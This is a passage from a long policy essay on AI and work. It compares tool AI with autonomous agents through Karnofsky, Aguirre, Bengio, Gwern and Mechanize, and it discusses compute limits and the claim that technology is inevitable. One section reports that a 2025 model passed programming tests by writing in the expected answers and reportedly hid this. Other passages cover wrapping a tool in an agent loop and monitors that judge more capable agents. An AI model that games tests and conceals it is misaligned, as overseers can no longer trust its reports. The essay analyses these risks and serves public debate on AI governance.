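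In February 2026 Acemoglu and colleagues wrote that they were "skeptical that AGI is anywhere close to imminent". In the essay that Huxiu presents, Acemoglu explained his forecast from two years earlier that AI would replace no more than 5 percent of human work within ten years. He had estimated that AI would be able to automate about 20 percent of the work in the American economy by the end of the 2020s, and that firms would automate about a quarter of that within the decade. He acknowledged that AI models had since improved far faster than he and many others had expected, but he had seen few applications that were easy to spread and transformed how firms produce things.

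In July 2026, hundreds of economists and technology leaders signed a statement from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), which Brynjolfsson directs. AP quotes its warning that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years", and MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026) quotes its call to "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society". Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson all signed it, which suggests that they took rapid progress seriously, though it didn't commit them to believing that AGI was near.

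Acemoglu remained hostile to AGI as a goal. In Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), he called the industry's focus on it "in all but name, an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work". He also doubted that AI companies were on course to build it. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) reprints an October post in which he suggested that they might be creating "distorted intelligence rather than superintelligence". He thinks of intelligence as general-purpose and well adapted to its surroundings, and he warned against confusing this with pursuing goals unsupervised, which plants and insects also do.

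If AI progresses faster than Acemoglu expects, the Turing Trap would become more dangerous, because more capable machines could replace more people. But complementary machines would also be harder to sell, because employers would have less need of a person to catch mistakes.

### Sharing the gains without the jobs

If machines replace most workers, a government could let that happen and share out the proceeds. Acemoglu has called it "a fantasy" to build shared prosperity mainly on redistribution. A critic in Boston Review replied that this attacks a straw man, since redistribution would have to be the main source of prosperity only if most people had no work, and Acemoglu doesn't expect that. The critic asked what should happen if 15 or 20 percent of people couldn't find work. Countries respond to climate change by trying to cut emissions and also preparing for higher temperatures. They could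 likewise try to steer AI and also prepare for failure, perhaps with a job guarantee or with incomes that don't depend on work.

Acemoglu also fears that people without meaningful employment would lack a social purpose. His critic pointed to surveys in which 53 percent of American workers were "not engaged" in their jobs and another 13 percent were "actively disengaged". About 15 million people in the United Kingdom volunteer, so paid work is not the only source of purpose. But most volunteers presumably have a wage or a pension to live on, so their experience is weak evidence about a society in which a fifth of adults can't find jobs.

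Brynjolfsson objects to redistribution because he doubts it would last. He compares it to the bargain economists proposed over free trade, in which countries would open their markets and use some of the extra wealth to compensate the people who lost out. Countries did open their markets, but the winners gained power and went back on the promise of compensation. This is a good reason to distrust similar promises about AI, especially since most of the people who lost out from trade could still vote and look for other work. But those people weren't powerless, and their anger helped bring back tariffs, although too late to save many of their jobs.

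Giving people a share in the machines might be safer than promising them an income. The theory behind the Turing Trap supports this, because it attributes bargaining power to control of the assets a business can't do without. A citizen who owned part of the machines would have a legal claim on their output and wouldn't depend on a payment that the government reconsidered every year. But a few shares don't give anyone control of a company, and capital ownership is far more unequal than wages. By Brynjolfsson's reasoning, workers would have to demand their shares while employers still needed their labor.

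## The safety case for tools instead of superintelligence

Even if workers got their shares and everyone lived comfortably on what the machines produced, people who worry about safety would still object to superintelligence, because an income wouldn't give anyone control over a system that can outthink all of us. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) compares a person in charge of such a system to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the bylaws required the company to do what the fern wanted, the fern couldn't follow the managers' decisions, let alone correct them. Aguirre is a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI.

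People concerned about wages and people concerned about safety can reach opposite conclusions about the same machine. Ride-hailing apps probably cut taxi drivers' earnings, but they are tools and don't threaten human control of the world. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre calls "huge labor displacement" probable even if developers build only tools, and he suggests a basic income or a basic stake in assets for everyone. A country could therefore follow his safety advice and still fall into the Turing Trap.

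### An AI that only recommends

In 2011 and 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who was helping to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, had to decide whether to recommend the Singularity Institute. The institute's researchers expected that an AI far more intelligent than people would reshape the world in pursuit of whatever goal its programmers had given it, so they wanted to work out a safe goal. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) thought that switching on such a machine would mean placing "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory". He put the chance of disaster above 90 percent even if 100 of the most intelligent and experienced people had checked the theory, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct mistakes along the way.

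He proposed that AI recommend actions and leave a person to decide whether to take them. An agent uses its data to calculate which action would most increase some quantity, then takes it. A tool does the same calculation but only displays the result, along with the likely consequences and other actions that scored well. His example is Google Maps, where a driver who dislikes the recommended route can change the settings and get another.

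*Tools versus agents*, a post about Karnofsky's idea, describes a hypothetical AI told to prevent human suffering. The AI comes up with two plans: kill everyone, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. Either plan would end suffering, but a person comparing them would approve only the second.

Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work as a tool because nearly all software already did, or easily could. Some people had told him that AI would become an agent by rewriting its own code. He replied that a tool could help design its successor in a process that stopped after a set number of rounds. If it needed more data, it could recommend data for people to collect. Others had told him that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He answered that anyone so reckless would ignore the Singularity Institute's safety theory too. This was a fair point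 against the institute, but it gives no reason to think people would settle for tools.

The proposal also assumed that programmers could write the calculation and the action as separate steps. Developers now train neural networks by adjusting huge collections of numbers until the network performs well, and nobody can find and delete the step that turns a plan into an action. Developers can still choose which software and accounts to connect a network to, but its behaviour also depends on its training.

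### Where intelligence, generality and autonomy meet

Aguirre describes AI systems by what they can do rather than how their code is organised, and treats AGI as a combination of three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out complex, multi-step tasks without much human oversight. It is strong in generality if it can do a wide range of things, including some it wasn't trained for, and strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best.

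A self-driving car is autonomous, but it only drives. AlphaFold is expert at predicting the shapes of proteins, but it does only that, and a scientist has to put its predictions to use. Aguirre thinks people can control systems that are strong in one or two of these properties, although two require much more effort. He thinks people are so effective because they combine all three, so a machine would need all three to replace us. His rules get stricter with each property a system is strong in.

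| Strong properties | Example | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A simple chatbot | No requirements | No requirements |
| One | AlphaFold; a self-driving car | No requirements | Possibly a safety case, depending on use |
| Two | MuZero, which learns many games without knowing their rules | Registration with the government | An approved safety case and independent audits |
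| Three | Full AGI | Government approval of a safety plan | A safety case that guarantees limited risk, and an off switch that nobody can remove |
| Any, if above the computing limits | Superintelligence | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a developer's written argument, with evidence, that a system's risks are acceptably low. By Aguirre's definitions, the leading systems of late 2026 probably belong in or near the fourth row, because they work as agents, cover many subjects and match experts at much of what they do. His rules would therefore have applied to the industry's main products, not only future ones.

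### Limits, liability and what to build instead

The last row depends on a limit on computing power. Developers measure training in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Aguirre would allow no more than 10^27 of them to go into a model and its output, which was more than any developer had used when he wrote. He would also limit a system's speed to 10^20 operations per second, by his estimates roughly what 10,000 of the newest AI chips could do at the time. These limits are meant to prevent a runaway, in which AI designs better AI faster than people can follow, but governments may not be able to enforce them.

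Aguirre admits that computing power is a blunt measure and that the limits wouldn't stop AGI unless they were quite low. For systems under the limits, he relies first on lawsuits, because legislators could change liability law faster than they could set up a regulator. Someone who sues a company normally has to show that it was at fault. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm even if it was careful, as the owner of a wild animal does. Aguirre would impose strict liability on developers of systems strong in all three properties, with criminal penalties for executives in the worst cases.

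A developer could escape strict liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Models that stayed below the computing limits by a factor of at least ten would also be exempt. These rules are meant to make tools cheaper to sell than agents, so that companies choose tools without being ordered to. But no one could collect damages after a catastrophe that destroyed the courts. Aguirre accepts that liability is the wrong way to prevent large-scale disasters, and he wants a licensing system to do that instead.

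Aguirre wants companies to build specialised tools for biologists, chemists and doctors instead of "a million digital geniuses". They could also combine several limited programs into a more capable system, provided that people could read the messages passing between the parts. The developer of a system that acts by itself would have to state the probability of a failure and justify the number, as aircraft makers do. Ideally the justification would be a mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always turn the system off. Aguirre says that such proofs work today only for short programs and simple properties.

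Building tools instead of superintelligence would delay some cures, which Aguirre's chapter acknowledges is a real loss. He responds to people like Barnett and colleagues that the world can still build superintelligence once someone knows how to do it safely, but it can't reverse a catastrophe. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how likely the catastrophe is, which Sytsma's model of the two economies left out.

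### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, wants to make an AI passive by changing how developers train it. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use them to answer questions, giving each answer a probability.

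Chatbots learn to imitate what people write, and then to give answers that people like. Scientist AI would instead treat what people write as evidence to be explained. If someone wrote that a drug works, the system would consider possible reasons they wrote it, including that they were selling the drug. It would also keep considering every theory that fit the data, so its answers would be uncertain when the evidence was inconclusive.

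Bengio and his colleagues suggested using Scientist AI to help scientists and to guard against other companies' agents. Before an agent acted, the system would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and software would block the action if the probability was too high. This is a big advantage over Karnofsky's version, which protects people only from the AI systems that run as tools. However, the guard depends on accurate estimates, and it would have to judge plans from agents that might be more capable than it is. Scientist AI was a research plan in 2025, which left open whether a system without goals would match agents at difficult science.

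### From essays to petitions

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, a single sentence calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Bengio signed, as did his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Apple's Steve Wozniak. So did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. They could agree partly because the statement didn't specify how to define the ban, detect violations or enforce it.

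The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 asks for much more. Its five headings are keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentration of power, protecting the human experience, preserving individual liberty and holding AI companies accountable. The signatories repeat the demand for a conditional ban on superintelligence. They also want mandatory off switches on powerful systems and a ban on designs that can copy themselves, improve themselves without supervision or resist shutdown. Bannon and Rice signed it too, along with religious leaders and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff.

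Aguirre's essay series *A Better Path*, published in May 2026, was an attempt to turn those principles into rules. Donline (2026), a blog that had signed the declaration, reposted the announcement, which lists four parts:

- a framework that ties responsibility to autonomy, so that controllable tools have an advantage in the market
- checks that become stricter as capability and risk increase
- controls on computing power that block superintelligence but leave other AI alone
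- a description of tool AI as "capable, economically competitive, and under genuine human control"

All four develop ideas from Aguirre's 2025 essay, which already predicted that tools would support an enormous industry. The claim that tools can compete economically is in tension with his liability scheme, which would hardly be necessary if tools could win customers without it. He also widened his target to include companies' races for people's attention and emotional attachment, which Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, a podcast episode about the series, covers alongside the races to automate work and build superintelligence. Karnofsky's distinction misses the concern about emotional attachment, since a chatbot that people fall in love with could be a tool by his definition.

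### Can a tool stay a tool?

People can use AI tools to do harm, as Karnofsky conceded from the start. In *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), he told Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and supporter of the Singularity Institute, that an AI which only made predictions would be "enormously dangerous" because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted. Aguirre gives the example of chemical weapons. A would-be poisoner today needs money to hire chemists and has to persuade them to do something plainly illegal, but a capable AI tool would supply the skill, so the poisoner wouldn't have to hire or persuade anyone.

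Aguirre proposes restricting who can use the most powerful tools and stopping companies from publishing them for anyone to modify. This would leave a few companies or governments in charge of the tools, which he also fears, so he suggests having public or non-profit organisations develop them. Misuse is a good reason to regulate tools, but not a reason to prefer agents, since criminals can misuse those too.

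People may also approve a tool's advice without checking it. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, warns that people check less as they come to trust a tool, and that the tool's summary of a plan may leave out a serious drawback. Aguirre wants people to make the important decisions themselves, not just approve them. That should work when a person can judge the advice, as with a route on a map. It is much less reassuring when a system recommends an economic policy whose effects nobody can predict, and the person has to rely on the system's own assessment.

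Gwern also doubts that a very capable tool would be passive internally. It would need to search and plan to find good answers, and some of that planning might start to serve goals of its own. Gwern thought this was mostly theoretical until GPT-3, an early language model, proved good at imitating agents although its developers had only trained it to predict text. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that AI becomes more driven as developers train it to be more effective. Its main example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model that sometimes passed programming tests by writing in the expected answers and, according to users, hid that it had done so. The example shows that training can produce behaviour that neither the developers nor the users wanted, but it doesn't show a passive tool turning into an agent, because Claude was already working as one.

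Feng and colleagues might reply that autonomy is a design decision, which developers can make separately from capability. This is true of how much a user takes part, since a developer can make any system stop and ask for approval. But requiring approval doesn't ensure that the system describes its plan honestly. Bengio's proposal is a better answer because it would change what the system learns to do, though it is still unproven.

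Tallinn's objection has held up best. He pointed out in 2011 that anyone could turn a tool into an agent by connecting it to a simple "master" program. The program would repeatedly ask the tool which data to send over the internet to achieve some goal, such as removing the oxygen from the atmosphere, and then send whatever the tool suggested. Karnofsky answered that Google Maps doesn't drive your car unless you connect it to the car, which he called "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". But several companies have since spent billions of dollars on self-driving cars. Gwern expects people to turn tools into agents because agents are worth more to their users.

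Aguirre counts even a passive system as autonomous if someone could easily make it so. His definition therefore covers almost any general model that is good at planning. In a footnote he concedes that it may be hard to make a very general and capable AI that nobody can easily turn into an agent. He suggests limiting its ability to plan or training it to avoid questions about what to do, but either would make it a worse adviser. His safest tools are therefore specialised ones like AlphaFold, which are quite different from the all-purpose assistants that most people now use.

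### The computing limits after Kaplan's figures

If a short program can turn a capable tool into an agent, a limit on how capable any model can become matters more. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes Claude, published data on how its models had improved. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he said that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure includes the later stages of training. A reply there quotes an Anthropic statement that some of these models "have pushed the frontier of capabilities".

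All of those models were at least ten times below Aguirre's training limit, so the limit would not have stopped any of them. The problem is worse for his liability scheme, which would exempt models from strict liability if they stayed far enough below both limits. He allowed the training cut-off for this exemption to be as high as 10^26, so an exemption meant for small and harmless models could have covered some of the most capable AI in the world, as long as it also ran slowly enough.

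This comparison may be a little unfair to Aguirre. His count is unusually broad. It includes the computing used to prepare data and, if a small model learns from a larger one, the larger model's training. Anthropic's figures might be higher by that method. According to the reply on LessWrong, the company's largest models may also have used more than 10^26 operations. Aguirre chose 10^27 to prevent superintelligence, and none of the 2026 models was superintelligent.

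The downward trend in the computing AI needs is a bigger problem for Aguirre than any single model. He cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given performance at image recognition has fallen 2.5-fold each year. If the same were true of general AI, a computing limit that just blocked some dangerous ability in March 2025 would have to be ten times lower by September 2027 to keep blocking it. Aguirre anticipated this and would let an international agency lower the limit, but he acknowledged that such a limit might not be useful for very long.

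Each reduction would also bring more organisations under the rules. Aguirre estimates that about $5 million worth of the newest chips in 2025 could perform 10^25 operations in several months, and that about $50 million worth could perform 10^26 in the same time. A great many companies and universities could afford that. backslashN called Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring large computing centres.

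One alternative is to limit what models can do instead of how much computing goes into them. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to base the limit on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Companies would agree on a series of limits and promise not to cross each one until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI. A cleverer algorithm couldn't get around such a limit, because a better model would have a lower loss however little computing it used. But the measure doesn't cover the next stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in how well they work as agents, which is the difference that matters most to people who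 want tools.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would instead limit all the computing that a company uses to make AI more capable. Their limit would cover the experiments through which researchers find better algorithms, so it could slow the progress that makes Aguirre's limit go out of date. Companies would have a motive to relabel this research as safety work or product development, so Westover and Sheffield would count doubtful cases toward the limit. They note that the simplest rule would be to count everything an AI company does.

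## The case that competition settles the matter

Limits on AI work only if companies and governments keep to them, and many people expect competition to stop them from doing so. These people often treat three separate claims as one. The first is that AI agents outperform tools, so firms that keep people in charge will lose to firms that don't. The second is that technologies arrive in a nearly fixed order, so a society that rejects a machine can only delay it. The third is that the machines that sell are the ones that survive in the market, whether or not they are the most intelligent or the best for their users.

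Any of these could be true without the others. Governments might ban agents even if agents beat tools in every market. A product can also sell without doing much good. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* mentions navigation apps, which send each driver down the quickest route but can make traffic worse for everyone when enough drivers use them. A driver who ignored the app would probably lose even more time, so drivers keep using it. Some researchers study this kind of selection with models from evolutionary biology.

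### People as the slowest step

Gwern, who wrote that essay, was answering Karnofsky's prediction that advanced AI would normally work as a tool. The essay's economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. When a machine speeds up one part of a job, the unchanged parts take up more and more of the time that remains. If the machine does a fraction p of the work s times faster, the whole job speeds up by this factor:

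Speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a job takes 100 minutes, and a person spends 10 of them reviewing the result. If AI does the other 90 minutes of work a hundred times faster, that part takes 0.9 minutes and the whole job takes 10.9. If AI also does the review at the same speed, the job takes one minute. Before AI, removing the review would have saved 10 percent of the time, but now automating it saves 91 percent. Faster AI makes the reviewer's position worse, because the job takes at least 10 minutes as long as a person does the review, however fast the AI is.

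In high-frequency trading, algorithms compete over tiny fractions of a second, so a firm can't stay profitable if its algorithms often have to wait for a person. Gwern points out that a firm might replace a person with a machine that is worse in most respects, as long as it is faster or cheaper. Competition could therefore favour agents that aren't especially intelligent. It could also leave nobody able to step in when an algorithm goes wrong, as happened at the trading firm Knight Capital, where losses mounted before staff could stop them.

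Armed forces face the same pressure. The US Air Force has struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones. American officials once insisted they would never use fully autonomous drones, but by 2019, according to Gwern, Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons whose actions people would only audit afterwards.

Most businesses aren't trading or fighting, though, and a ten-minute delay costs them very little. If the reviewer in the example earns $60 an hour, each review costs $10. If reviews prevent one $10,000 mistake in every 500 jobs, each is worth $20, so the firm should keep them unless customers will pay a lot for speed. The firm could also have the person review only every tenth job, which would reduce the average time per job to 1.9 minutes. I suspect many reviewers would lose their influence this way, without anyone deciding to remove them.

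Amdahl's law also applies to delays not caused by people. If the same job included a 100-minute laboratory test, automating the review would cut the total only from 110.9 minutes to 101. The argument is much stronger for software and trading than for drugs or bridges. Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents. Gwern also lists a dissenting work, Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argues that specialised tools will win economically.

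### Learning by acting

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose what to study learns faster than one that takes whatever data it receives.

A system that has to find an alloy's melting point on a scale with 1,000 steps will need around a thousand results if they come from random temperatures. If it can choose its own tests, it can try the middle of the remaining range each time, and ten tests are enough. In simple problems like this, choosing the tests reduces the number of examples needed for an error of ε from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

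Choosing actions matters even more when success takes a long series of correct moves. A collection of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a system that only studied the collection could never learn to grip. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves of human players. Playing against itself then took it into positions that weren't in its data from human games, and raised it from professional to superhuman strength.

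The essay adds a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, since an agent can choose to do nothing except give advice. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when it shouldn't act, and it leaves out cost. Gwern acknowledges that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing to train. Some customers would presumably also pay extra for software that couldn't withdraw money from their bank accounts.

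Gwern also uses "acting" in two senses. The argument is a good reason for developers to let AI act while it learns, but not for customers to let it act on their behalf. An algorithm that chooses which photographs to study affects only its own training. A developer could let a system learn this way in a laboratory and then sell it as an adviser, just as AlphaGo could suggest moves to a human player.

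### Does the intelligence come from agency?

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, thought Gwern had misjudged where AI gets its intelligence. In Windows on Theory's *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), he compared a language model to a forklift, which supplies the strength for whatever job its user chooses. Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, a stage that involves no goals and no actions in the world. Barak reckoned that pretraining took 99.9 percent of the computing and that a light "adapter" then turned the model into a chatbot or an agent. He accepted that agents are useful and that companies would build them. But he expected most of a model's intelligence to come from prediction, because a model that needs trillions of training steps can't take an action and wait for the result at every step.

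His figure stayed roughly accurate for more than a year. The Chinese company DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts post-training, the work of turning a pretrained model into a useful product, at 5,000 of 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 0.2 percent. Developers then began to use much more computing for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 3.75 percent as much computing as pretraining. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), it took more than 10 percent. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* describes a coding agent whose post-training used more computing than its base model's pretraining, though a specialised coding model may not be typical.

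The extra spending seems to have worked. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, and 18 months of improvement came from the later training alone. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, thinks that models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length have probably sped up AI progress in general. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, compares the computing needed for the best post-training by November 2026 to that needed for pretraining in early 2023, when few organisations could still afford it.

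Barak was right that reinforcement learning needs a good predictor to start from. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* using chess, where a computer can check every move. They pretrained small language models on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, models with more pretraining learned faster from reinforcement learning and finished stronger. But the best share of training to devote to reinforcement learning rose with the total budget. For a model with 20 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), it rose from 5 to 32 percent.

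The same experiment gives mixed evidence on what reinforcement adds. On easy puzzles, reinforcement mostly made the model choose correct moves it already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves that had been almost absent and sometimes reinforced wrong ones. When Shen and colleagues allowed sixteen attempts at each puzzle, the larger models hardly improved, which suggests that much of the gain was reliability.

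Reinforcement learning is also slow, as the title of Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* suggests. A model trained to predict text gets feedback on every word, whereas one trained by reinforcement to solve a puzzle may write a long chain of reasoning and learn only whether the answer was right. Yet Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks they couldn't do before, however long they thought.

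Barak's "adapter" is therefore no longer light, and Gwern's prediction about learning looks better than it did in 2023. This doesn't quite settle whether agents will beat tools, because a model can learn chess by reinforcement and still only recommend moves. But developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to teach models to complete whole tasks. Scale AI, which supplies training data to several large developers, said that reinforcement learning now made up most of its work (Kantrowitz 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). The company sells that service, so it has a reason to overstate demand, but the leading systems of late 2026 do work as agents.

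### Mechanize's argument from history

Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, think a society that admits agents are better can't choose not to build them. In their October 2025 essay they compare civilisation to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water will eventually reach the valley floor. In their view humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever it decides.

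They begin with the fact that inventions depend on earlier inventions. Nobody could build a telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses. An article in the magazine Asterisk, by the creator of a database of more than 1,550 technologies, agrees that inventions form a sort of tree. But it also describes inventions that came long after their prerequisites. People had water clocks at least 3,500 years ago and blown glass about 2,000 years ago, yet the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, a few decades after Europeans had invented mechanical clocks. The database's creator doesn't think the tree can predict the next big technology.

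Barnett and colleagues reply, in effect, that delays like this are unusual, because several people often invent the same thing at once. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. Barnett and colleagues quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who considered such multiple discoveries the rule and thought the exceptions needed explaining. They apply the same reasoning to AI. They estimate that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

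This is good evidence that no single inventor is indispensable. If Bell had gone into another trade, we would still have telephones. It is much weaker evidence about what whole societies can choose, because Hall and Héroult read the same science and could sell cheap aluminium to the same sorts of customers, and nobody was trying to steer either of them towards a different metal.

Isolated societies are a better test because they couldn't copy one another. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from Europe for more than 10,000 years. Yet they had irrigated farms, cities on a grid, currency, a nobility, tax officials and a standing army, as the Spanish did. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

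In *Technocalvinism*, Drago responds with the example of the wheel. Children in ancient Mexico had wheeled toys, but adults didn't use wheels for transport. Historians often explain this by the lack of suitable animals to pull carts. Drago replies that people can push carts, and that the Incas had llamas but used them to carry loads, not to pull carts. He may dismiss the historians too quickly, since a wheelbarrow isn't much use on a steep mountain path. But if animals and terrain do explain why adults didn't use wheels, then two societies can know about the same invention and use it quite differently.

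A determinist could respond that the Aztecs managed without carts only until the Spanish arrived. An isolated society can survive inefficient choices, but modern countries have rivals. This seems to me the strongest version of Mechanize's case, though it now depends on whether rivals can agree to hold back, rather than on each problem having one best solution. We can't learn that from the history of separate civilisations.

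### What the failed bans prove

The essay supports its case with a list of failed bans. Catholic monarchies censored the printing press but couldn't stop Protestantism from growing. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition, but its controls collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. Barnett and colleagues discount the apparent successes against nuclear power and human cloning, arguing that nuclear power had good substitutes and cloning would take decades to bring benefits. They conclude that no ban can hold against a technology that gives its adopters a quick and overwhelming advantage.

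Drago objects that nothing could refute this theory. Its defenders can call a technology decisive if people develop it, and say it was unimportant or that its time hasn't come if people don't. A determinist could answer by naming the decisive technologies in advance, with dates. Barnett and colleagues name one, the automation of virtually all jobs, but they give no date, so a century without it wouldn't prove them wrong.

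They also concede that societies may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. This weakens their case more than they seem to notice. If people can delay one technology while they speed up another, they can change the order in which the two arrive, which was supposed to be roughly fixed. Drago gives the example of computer security, where nothing requires attack tools to come before defence tools.

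Even when a technology is certain to arrive, people can still influence when it arrives, how widely it is used, and what is built alongside it. A delay could let a weaver retire at sixty instead of losing the trade at thirty, or give researchers the time they need to make AI safe. Solar panels and wind turbines once cost far more than coal, but governments and investors supported them until they could compete. Drago wants the same support for AI that keeps people useful.

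### From cleaning robots to every job

Barnett and colleagues use the example of a cleaning robot to extend their argument from history to full automation. Unlike a better vacuum, the robot needs nobody to operate it. They expect other jobs to be automated in the same way, since a machine could in principle do any task, and they warn that a country that doesn't adopt AI will quickly fall far behind.

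But a country that rejects AI altogether is very different from one that uses it and keeps people in charge. Sytsma's median growth rates imply that after twenty years, an economy with agents would be about 1.7 times as large as one with tools. That gap is big and might decide a war, but other countries have lived with bigger ones. Some customers may also keep paying for work because a human does it, as parents might with childcare. The room-cleaning example shows why robots would spread, but not that they would replace every cleaner, let alone workers in every other job.

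Drago hopes that people will pay for AI that keeps them employable, which would give its makers a large market and plenty of feedback from users. This hope is weaker in one respect now that agents have improved. Most were unreliable when Drago wrote, and Drago treated it as agreed that assistants were more useful for the time being. By December 2026, agents were often doing long software tasks by themselves. The proposal also has a deadline, as Drago acknowledges, because people who have already lost their wages can't buy much.

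The main product Drago recommends is a personal AI that knows its owner's values and skills, completes tasks for them and trades with other people's AIs. Drago's company, Workshop Labs, is developing it. Such a system would be an agent rather than a tool, so even Drago, a leading critic of Mechanize, seems to accept that agents will do much of the work. Drago wants to change who owns them.

### "Someone else will build it"

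Barnett and colleagues say the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to start it. Drago thinks this way of talking lets engineers feel blameless, and calls it "technocalvinism" after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved.

The excuse that others would automate the economy anyway fits badly with Mechanize's own goals. If others would do it just as soon, Mechanize makes no difference and can't take credit for earlier cures. If Mechanize does bring the cures forward, it is also responsible for bringing forward the job losses and leaving governments less time to prepare.

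Matthew Barnett, one of Mechanize's founders, has himself suggested that those costs could be severe. Earlier in 2025, in an article that Drago quotes, he guessed that wages had a one in three chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Mechanize has since argued that taxes, investments and charity would support people, pointing out that rich countries already redistribute income on a massive scale. But they redistribute it mostly among citizens whose work is still needed, which is why Brynjolfsson doubts that such promises would last.

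"Someone else would have done it" is normally a weak defence. A getaway driver is still to blame even if the robbers had another driver available. A more respectable version is that a careful developer joins a race so that a reckless one doesn't win. That developer would need evidence that it is more careful and that its joining doesn't make everyone else go faster. Mechanize doesn't attempt this defence in its essay, because it argues that going faster is good.

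Drago suspects that Mechanize calls automation inevitable because it needs to recruit engineers, and asks why anyone would have to work for something that was bound to happen. This is a little unfair, since people can expect something and still want it sooner. But Mechanize does sell automation, and Workshop Labs sells an alternative, so both have a commercial reason to believe what they say. Drago has a stronger argument that a few talented people still matter. Meta reportedly offered one AI researcher a billion dollars, then added another half a billion after the researcher refused. A company wouldn't pay that much for someone whose choices had no effect on the pace of AI.

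Each developer may still be right that stopping alone would achieve little, but they might still be able to stop together if each would do so on condition that the others did. Another critic of Mechanize argues similarly that humanity looks powerless over technology because it currently coordinates badly, and that better ways to coordinate, perhaps with help from AI, could change this. Sceptics answer that civilisations take a century or more to change that much, and that AI development may not allow that much time.

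## Can the two kinds of machine be told apart?

Rivals who agree not to build certain machines have to know which machines those are. A government that wants to tax automation, or to fund AI that helps workers, must also tell the two kinds apart, and must do so before the machine has changed anyone's wages. To a transport official funding tools for drivers in 2008, navigation software would have looked like an excellent choice, but ride-hailing apps later used it to undercut taxi drivers.

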